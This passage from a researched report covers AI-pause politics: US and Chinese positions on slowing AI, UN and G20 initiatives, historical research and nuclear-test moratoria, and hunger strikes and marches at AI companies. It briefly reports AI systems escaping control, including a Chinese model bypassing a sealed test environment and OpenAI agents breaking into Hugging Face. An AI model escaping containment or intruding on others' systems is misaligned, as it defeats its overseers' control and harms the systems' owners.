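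Bauschard objects that "lead" is too vague to support a conclusion about military domination. One country could have the best mathematical model while the other had more robots in its factories, and drones also need minerals, engineers and supply chains. He adds that Amodei fears AI could escape human control, yet assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. Bauschard still thinks the United States cannot stop alone, but he warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous too, because Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American development before the advantage became permanent.

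### What China has said about losing control of AI

Chinese officials were planning for a loss of control before the American companies called for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a government safety framework from September 2024 stated that a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power could not be ruled out. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the third edition, released in September 2026, warned of a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control.

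Xi has called for AI to always remain under human control. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that countries should be more aware of the risks and make sure AI was "secure and controllable", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places and welcomed the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China hosts in Shanghai. These measures spread AI without slowing its development.

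The Chinese government criticized Amodei's September essay, which asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

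If American companies slowed down and changed nothing else, China could catch up, so Beijing would have little reason to object. Its complaint makes more sense as a reaction to the export controls on chips. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because the controls that lengthen the American lead also make China less willing to negotiate. An agreement that froze both countries where they are would leave China behind permanently, and China would probably want something in return, such as better chips.

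An editorial in the state-run China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's advance, but also said the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone".

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Strict enough standards could limit Chinese developers, but speeding up legislation does not commit China to slowing AI development. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system that relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards and outside testing, but China has not proposed embedded evaluators.

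Later that month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. A shorter version, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the warning on 27 November. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet.

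That is good evidence that the party allows, and perhaps wants, serious discussion of the danger, but much weaker evidence that China would stop. The Qiushi essay also blames "certain countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and it recommends gradual, flexible cooperation, starting with better tools for identifying risks.

Other evidence suggests that China sees less urgency. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI throughout the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. If so, China might give up less than the United States under a ban on superintelligence, but it would also see less need for one. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese developers had to speed up before they would "also feel the risks". They may feel them soon. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed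 a sealed test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

### The incident hotline and the US–China dialogue

When Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence" and to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). These measures provide for sharing information but do not limit AI development.

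A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If escaped agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese power company from American servers, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and a quick admission from Washington could stop it from retaliating. Reports of serious incidents might also provide the strong evidence of danger that Amodei thought was missing. But governments would have to report embarrassing incidents, and each would worry about revealing its weaknesses to its main rival.

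The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. But AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. No terms have been published for his "joint guardrails" of November, so nobody can tell whether they limit development.

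The objection that China would refuse a pause is incomplete, because the American government currently refuses one too, and more explicitly. At the Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Nobody can know how China would answer a serious American offer until the United States makes one.

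### The Security Council and the Manchester Compact

Kratsios was responding to the companies. France had convened the session on 23 September, and Amodei, Altman and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave evidence. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, together with common tests for misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted countries to report serious incidents internationally, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The weapons ban would restrict one use of AI, but the tests and reports would only provide information unless governments also agreed to block models that failed.

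Delangue was worried less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries having all of it, and defended open models. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Kratsios wanted the UN to share best practices and not to establish "a global regulatory scheme" (quoted in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Indian Express). The session was a briefing and imposed no limits. The Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China each have a veto.

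Britain is trying a different forum, the G20 group of large economies, which it chairs in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue as chair. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and wanted countries to agree that people must always keep control.

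The compact as announced sets no limit on capabilities or on the pace of development. Independent checks could slow developers if they had to stop after failing one, but Britain has not proposed such a penalty. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it more useful for this purpose than a group of democracies. But it works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so the United States could easily reduce the compact to a statement of principles.

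### Three earlier pauses

Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before, though never in the same circumstances. One example in the table below is gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals.

| Pause | Who stopped | Who verified | How long it held | Why it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists, at the request of 11 colleagues | Nobody | About 7 months | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
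| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | The US government stopped funding it | The funding agencies | 38 months | The government adopted a review process |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Each side, mostly from a distance | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. At Asilomar in California the following February, about 150 people agreed to keep the riskiest experiments off limits and to match the precautions for the rest to the hazard, for instance by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

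As with AI, people doing the work raised the alarm while the danger was still uncertain. But the biologists had a much easier problem. They mostly relied on public grants, had few products at stake and could describe the precautions they needed. AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and their models have already escaped from containment. The biologists soon came under commercial pressure too. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a San Francisco laboratory used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet certified. The scientists' voluntary pause also did not restrain the Soviet government, which was building a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons when Soviet scientists attended Asilomar.

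The gain-of-function pause began in October 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017, officials replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

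The US pause on funding gain-of-function research resembles a pause on AI because accidents prompted it and officials had to predict how dangerous an experiment's result would be. Its exemptions show how a pause can shrink without formally ending. But the government's power came from its grants, which frontier AI companies do not need. It only asked privately funded researchers to join, and other countries were free to carry on. The new review process did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function work.

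The nuclear testing moratorium is the closest political comparison, because it involved rival states that expected the technology to decide a war. The United States and Britain stopped testing by the end of October 1958, as treaty talks opened in Geneva, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later. They did so without a treaty or inspectors. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The other three did not immediately resume testing, although the Soviet Union later used the French tests as an excuse for resuming its own. China's absence from an AI pause would matter much more, because China is the second-strongest AI developer.

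The moratorium also had the problems that people predict for an AI pause. The United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the moratorium began, and AI companies might likewise rush to finish large training runs before a deadline. Weapons designers kept working while testing was suspended. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, amid the Berlin crisis, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test.

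Countries could check on one another because seismographs and air samples reveal a large nuclear explosion from far away. These methods could not reliably detect small underground tests, and American scientists secretly ran experiments during the moratorium that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. An AI training run can't be detected in these ways, though a big one needs a data centre that satellites can see.

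In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and they continued testing underground for almost three decades. A similar agreement on AI would cover the largest data centres but leave out smaller training runs and research. That omission would become more serious every year as algorithms improved.

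## Protest groups and the hunger strikes at AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The American and Chinese governments have not agreed to stop frontier development, and the AI companies say they can't stop for long on their own. Since 2023 a few small groups have tried to change this by protesting, mostly outside the companies' offices in San Francisco and London. Their members broadly agree about the danger but disagree about whether to break the law, and whether to demand that a company stop or only that it promise to stop if its rivals do.

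### The groups and their methods

PauseAI keeps to lawful protest. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its members held their first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it now has chapters in several countries and that the Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. She vets volunteers and tightly controls the group's messages. In April 2026 she was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, which she called "democratic change through democratic means".

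Members of Stop AI break the law on purpose, though the group forbids violence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been in PauseAI, founded it in 2024 to use civil disobedience. Elmore says she kicked them out of PauseAI. Stop AI wants a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. They also used the resulting trial for publicity. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

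Stop the AI Race organises marches. Its founder, Michaël Trazzi, is a filmmaker and former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025. The group asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing if every other major company does too. Pull the Plug, a British group, favours disruption, but it has also joined PauseAI's British branch in an ordinary march.

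These groups are small and overlap a good deal. Reichstadter, for example, has belonged to PauseAI, co-founded Stop AI and marched with Stop the AI Race.

### Stop AI's split over violence

In late 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared within days. Stop AI feared he might attack OpenAI, so its members warned the company and the police. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, but no attack occurred. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

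Stop AI says it removed Reichstadter in 2025 as well, and that its present leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence. Goldman gives no reason for the removal. Reichstadter's protests, before and since, have been blockades, marches and fasts.

On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home. The 20-year-old man accused of the attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence, although in one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

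Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks the mere existence of protest groups should not be blamed for such acts, and that ignoring people's concerns can make some of them more extreme. Two cases are too few to show who is right. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, but Kirchner already had that outlet and, if the accounts of the argument are right, had lost faith in it.

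### Guido Reichstadter at Anthropic, September 2025

Reichstadter was 45 when he began the first known hunger strike outside an AI company. In April 2022 he had fasted for two weeks in Miami over climate change, and that June he had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* (Morgan 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). He told Morgan that he first worried about very powerful AI as a student, and that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the fear more concrete.

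He ate his last meal on 31 August 2025. The next day he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco, and gave a security guard in the lobby a letter for Dario Amodei. In it he asked for a meeting to discuss the dangers of the technology. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists his three demands:

1. Anthropic should stop endangering people's lives by developing AI.
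2. It should use its resources to end the global AI race through international negotiations.
3. Amodei should explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives.

The first demand would have required Anthropic to give up most of its business, whatever its rivals did, while the third would have required very little. Reichstadter also said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, so a meeting might have ended the strike without changing what the company was building. Anthropic may have worried that meeting him would encourage more hunger strikes.

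He was also trying to reach Anthropic's staff. On a video call with one of the London strikers, he told the Bible story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

Anthropic did not publicly respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, around the end of September. One headline gave 31, probably by counting the day he stopped. In his closing statement he accused the AI industry of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" and governments of protecting it. In early December he was in a San Francisco jail, accused of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

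### Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet at Google DeepMind

Trazzi began his strike on 5 September 2025 outside Google DeepMind's offices at King's Cross in London, partly to support Reichstadter. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined him two days later.

Trazzi stopped on 11 September, his seventh day, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Long fasts can cause lasting injury or death, and his case shows that fasting can cause medical problems within a week. Sheremet, who had said he would fast for one to three weeks, continued alone. He had also stopped by the time Reichstadter did, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026).

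Their demand was much narrower than Reichstadter's. Trazzi called on everyone at DeepMind to do what they could to end the race, but he specifically asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi told the magazine Dazed that he had looked for something that would make the world better but that Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". Trazzi later wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter.

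Reichstadter asked a company to stop, while Trazzi asked the head of a company to say that it would stop if its rivals did. The second request is much easier to grant, as the earlier payoff table shows. If a company stops alone, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. If it promises to stop only if all its rivals do, its payoff stays at 1 if they refuse and rises to 3 if they accept.

News reports often missed this difference. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Reichstadter, like Trazzi, wanted a halt only if other companies paused, although the demands it listed had no such condition. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) made the opposite mistake and reported that Trazzi had demanded a freeze on AI development.

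A few other people held or considered hunger strikes. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter in San Francisco, said she might start one. Samuel Shadrach, who writes on the forum LessWrong, held one and gave an interview on its eighth day.

### Could the companies have granted what the strikers asked?

Mikhail Samin, who also campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, talked to Reichstadter before the Anthropic strike and was not convinced by his reasoning. During the strikes, Samin published a criticism of them online. He admired the strikers' courage but thought they would fail, and he asked them not to risk their lives.

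Samin accepted that hunger strikes sometimes work. He thought they need a just demand, a sound strategy, supporters, and a target that must either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He did not think a handful of outsiders could get AI companies to give in by refusing to eat, and he did not expect much press coverage in the United States. Someone who hears that a man is starving himself over AI learns that the man is frightened, but not why scientists think AI might kill everyone. Samin feared that this would make people more likely to dismiss the whole cause.

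Trazzi replied during his own strike that the criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter, because DeepMind could grant Trazzi's demand and the demand was reasonable given Hassabis's past statements about safety. He said he had not tried to make Hassabis look like a villain. He also said that Business Insider had already published two articles, that he had given three interviews in the past day, and that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to offer support.

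Samin agreed that he had been thinking mainly of the Anthropic strike, but he had two objections to the London one. He argued that a hunger strike makes its target look cruel even if the striker doesn't want that, so a striker who doesn't want it should protest some other way. He also thought the promise would never take effect, because the other companies would almost certainly not stop unless the US government made them. He thought Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

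Others in the discussion thought this supposed weakness made the demand clever, because Hassabis could easily make a promise he would probably never have to keep, and campaigners could then ask the other chief executives why they had not done the same. One critic had told Trazzi in person that a hunger strike by someone who was not prepared to die was an empty threat, so DeepMind should ignore it. The critic also did not want Trazzi to be prepared to die, since he could do far more good alive.

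Samin was right that one conditional promise would not stop anybody. If eight major companies each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a halt and decided independently, all eight would agree only about 17 per cent of the time. But Trazzi was counting on the fact that they would not decide independently, since each promise makes it harder for the next company to refuse.

If every company promises to stop once the others *have stopped*, they can all keep their word and go on racing, because nobody has to go first. Trazzi's original request avoided part of this problem, because under it DeepMind would have to halt once the others *agreed* to. Someone would still have to set a date and check that everyone had stopped.

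Trazzi had offered to revisit the argument with Samin at the end of the year. He answered with a 22-minute documentary, released in January 2026 and announced in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026). He pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and to support from employees inside DeepMind. The coverage is reasonable evidence against Samin's prediction that the press would take little notice. The claim of employee support rests on Trazzi's word, and those who sympathised with him may already have been worried about AI.

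### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

Hassabis answered a question similar to Trazzi's in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause on developing bigger models, to "give regulation time to catch up" and let society adjust, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. Hassabis replied, "I think so." He added that he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

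Trazzi's group, Stop The AI Race, took this as near agreement. It told people signing up for a march that Hassabis had said he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been "the main ask" of the London protest.

Hassabis's answer was not quite what the strikers had asked for, because Trazzi had wanted him to say what DeepMind would do and Chang asked what he would advocate. A chief executive can recommend a pause without committing the company to it, and DeepMind belongs to Google, whose leaders would presumably have a say. "I think so" is also a hesitant answer to a hypothetical question. Still, it is the closest that the head of a frontier company came to granting a hunger striker's demand. If Hassabis had wanted collaboration for years, as he said, the strike may not have changed his mind.

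Asked about slowing down at the same meeting, Amodei said that he and Hassabis would "figure something out" if it were only the two of them. Like Hassabis, he made slowing down conditional on what others did. He said nothing in public about Reichstadter's letter.

### The marches of 2026

After Davos, Trazzi began asking all the chief executives, instead of just one, for a conditional promise. The table shows the main marches and demonstrations that followed in 2026.

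| Date | City | Route or place | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February | London | OpenAI, Google, Meta | More than 300 |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Between 200 and 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | Dozens |
| 19 November | San Francisco | Anthropic | More than 100 |

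PauseAI's British branch organised the London march with Pull the Plug and other groups. It wanted chief executives to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international rules. PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI.

Trazzi led the San Francisco protest in March, weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), he announced a coalition that included Nate Soares of MIRI and the statistician Will Fithian, who later helped write the hardwired-pause proposal. Reichstadter also marched, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Trazzi claimed afterwards that the march, which drew fewer than 200 people, was the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

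Estimates of the July crowd vary. Trazzi had expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Financial Express put the crowd at about 400. Hunter (2026) wrote only "hundreds" in *Photos*, a local report.

Stop the AI Race had a single demand, but the July marchers worried about extinction, lost jobs, rising rents and the environment. Some carried signs reading "Stop slop", a reference to low-quality AI content. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but the "elegance" of the conditional promise the group demanded had won him over.

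By then, Trazzi was asking for more than the promise. He wanted countries, including China, to agree to stop training larger models. Under his proposal, people could keep using existing models, and researchers would switch to working on narrower systems and alignment.

He told the Los Angeles Times (*They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat*) that the problem was the pressure to compete, "not the companies themselves being evil". But according to the Chronicle, he also led the July crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei. Samin had warned that a hunger strike turns its target into a villain, and that seems hard to avoid at a march too.

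After the July march, the group planned to stand outside Anthropic every day until the companies met its demands. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for comment. Ten days after the march, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The September march took place five days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, but it was much smaller than the earlier San Francisco marches, perhaps partly because it fell on a Thursday and they were on Saturdays. The organisers also asked for much more. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that they wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency, governments to sign a treaty limiting the capabilities of advanced AI, and employees to leave OpenAI and Anthropic. Trazzi said industry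 leaders had already asked the US government for regulation and been rebuffed.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, protesters returned to its headquarters. Police arrested at least four people for blocking the front doors. One was Reichstadter (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Members of Stop AI, which says it removed him in 2025, were also demonstrating there.

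### Elliot Callender at Anthropic, from 23 November 2026

Four days later Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He had taken part in earlier protests against Anthropic and OpenAI. On 27 November several outlets were still reporting that he was on the third day of his strike, although according to his own daily posts he had reached the fifth.

Callender's main demand is that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement. He has listed eight conditions and said that any one of them would end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) sets them out:

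1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty between two countries, presumably the United States and China.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses its executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the United States.
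5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition.
6. Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set for himself.

Anthropic could meet only the first two of these conditions by itself, and the second is unrealistic. Eighty per cent of the $81 billion it raised on 19 November alone would be about $65 billion, far more than anyone could sensibly spend on lobbying.

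The warning is a much more practical request. Under the heading, Anthropic would have to explain instrumental convergence, say how long researchers have discussed extinction, and refer users to the Hugging Face incident. TechSpot pointed out that Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI might cause such a catastrophe. Showing every customer the same warning would be embarrassing and might reduce sales, but it would not slow Anthropic's research. That partly answers Samin's complaint about demands no company would grant, although Anthropic would still be giving in to one person's fast.

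The limit on his health is the most reassuring of the eight conditions, provided he notices in time that he has reached it and keeps to it. Barrientos, in *Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic Hits Day Three*, found no information about whether the striker had medical supervision. A critic of the London strike would say that the limit weakens the pressure on Anthropic, which can wait.

Callender has said he could continue for more than 40 days, and that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. If Anthropic puts up the warning, he plans to demand the same of OpenAI. He has also urged Californians to ask Governor Gavin Newsom for a special legislative session on recursive self-improvement. Barrientos found no response from Newsom's office.

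A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, several others sat with him around a table set with empty plates. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. The small number of people fasting fits that description, though it may also mean that many advocates share Samin's doubts.

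Anthropic did not immediately comment when Davis asked about the strike, and Barrientos found no public reply to the demands. The company told AFP, in coverage of the protests on the day of the share sale, that it had not yet reached recursive self-improvement. But Davis notes that in its filing for the sale, Anthropic said its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against it.

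Both statements can be true, because Anthropic uses the term only for the fully autonomous end point, while Callender seems to mean any use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic has nothing to stop yet under its own definition, but it would have to give up much of how it now works under Callender's.

On 30 November, the strike's eighth day, Anthropic announced the delay in training its next model. The delay met none of Callender's conditions, and he was still outside the building on 2 December, his tenth day without food.

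## How hunger strikes worked in earlier campaigns

Most of the best-known hunger strikers of the past century were prisoners who put pressure on the people holding them. Guido Reichstadter, Elliot Callender and the strikers in London sat outside companies that had no power over them or duty to look after them.

Fasting at somebody's door is much older than the prison hunger strike. Under the Senchus Mór, a code of early Irish law, a person with a grievance could fast on the wrongdoer's doorstep. If the wrongdoer let the person die, he owed the family compensation (Shwaikh and Gould, *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine*, 2023). In British India, peasants fasted at moneylenders' doors to get more time to repay, even after the government abolished the practice by decree in 1861. Unlike the wrongdoer under Irish law, an AI company in San Francisco is not legally answerable for a person who fasts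 at its door.

### Why starving oneself can put pressure on someone else

Workers who go on strike cost their employer money. They lose wages too, but only as a side effect, and they would happily let a rich sympathiser replace them. A hunger striker's own suffering is the point of the protest, and it need not cost the target anything. The Oxford sociologist Michael Biggs calls this communicative suffering. Biggs (2014), in *When Costs are Benefits*, distinguishes voluntary sacrifice, in which protesters choose to suffer for a cause, from unequal harm, in which someone powerful hurts a person who does not hurt them back. He describes seven ways in which these can change people's minds, and thinks four matter most in practice:

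1. Supporters who see unequal harm sympathise with the victim and become angry with the authorities.
2. Supporters who see a sacrifice feel grateful, and so feel they ought to contribute too.
3. Supporters who see a sacrifice conclude that the protester is sincere.
4. Onlookers who see unequal harm begin to doubt that the authorities are in the right.

Sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because an opportunist would give up once the suffering outweighed the fame. Gandhi needed such evidence in 1918, when he led locked-out textile workers in Ahmedabad. They complained that he travelled by car and ate elegant food while they starved. The next day he gave up food and cars until they won a 35 per cent rise or died fighting for it. The employers agreed to a compromise two days later.

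A fast about AI can work in the second and third ways, but hardly in the first or fourth, because nobody is hurting the striker. A fast outside Anthropic also doesn't give onlookers the kind of evidence about AI that civil rights protesters gave about segregation. When black Americans went to jail for trying to buy lunch at a segregated counter, they showed onlookers how much segregation hurt them, which was part of what people were arguing about.

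Biggs distinguishes communicative suffering from coercion, though he says many protests combine the two. The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks prison hunger strikes are coercive. In *The Right to Hunger Strike* (2023), she says a mugger threatens your life to get your money, whereas the hunger striker's threat is "your money or my life!" The threat works on prison authorities because they have a duty to keep prisoners alive, so they have to give in, force-feed the striker or answer for a death. A striker who is free to go home can still communicate, but has much less power to coerce.

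Either kind of striker needs allies. USC Dornsife's *Inmates' hunger strikes take powerful stands against injustice* notes that serious decline often takes weeks or months, which gives allies time to build pressure. The target can wait out a striker who has few allies.

### How often hunger strikes succeed

In *Starving for change*, Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm (2008) compiled a dataset of hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004, using reports in the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. They found that most strikes were small and brief, and that strikes against governments were relatively successful. Delmas explains that such studies count a strike as a success if the authorities meet the demands and as a failure if it ends without any gains. On her reading of their results, nearly half of strikes succeed.

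That surprisingly high rate probably doesn't describe hunger strikes in general, because newspapers miss most of them. *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) lists 292 strikes in under 11 years, drawn from the medical records of one American state's prisons, and 71 per cent of the strikes lasted three days or less. British prisons recorded 45 in the last five months of 1913, according to Villanova University's *Hunger Strike in British Prisons 1913-1940*.

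Suppose 20 out of 100 strikes succeed, and newspapers report 10 of the successes and 12 of the 80 failures. A researcher who relied on newspapers would find 10 successes in 22 strikes, or 45 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent. Newspapers also miss quiet concessions, which could make the success rate look too low. RTÉ's *'A Shocking Weapon'* says that Irish strikes around the War of Independence usually lasted a few days and often ended in a compromise or a transfer to another prison.

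The result also depends on when researchers consider a strike over. In 2013, 30,000 prisoners in California began refusing meals, mainly to protest long-term solitary confinement. About 100 were still refusing meals when the strike ended two months later, with a promise of legislative hearings but no major concessions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inmates end California prison hunger strike*. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *California inmates hunger strike to improve prison conditions, 2013* gives it 0 out of 6 for achieving its demands. But in 2015 California settled a lawsuit by prisoners and agreed to stop isolating people indefinitely just for belonging to a gang. The lawsuit predated the strike, so it is hard to say how much credit the strikers deserve.

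*Achieving justice by starvation* (Hagesæter, 2014), a master's thesis, sorted hunger strikes reported in the media into four outcomes: concession, surrender, death and forced end. Coalition governments were more willing to concede, and governments learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. Strikers had slightly better chances in non-democracies. This appears to conflict with Biggs's view that communicative suffering works best on rulers who answer to voters and a free press. However, it could be another effect of relying on media reports, since a strike in a dictatorship may need to be unusually large before foreign reporters hear about it.

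The success rate comes largely from strikes against governments, many of them by prisoners who wanted something their jailers could easily provide, such as better food or more visits. It therefore doesn't support giving the AI strikers a one-in-two chance of success.

### The suffragettes and the release law of 1913

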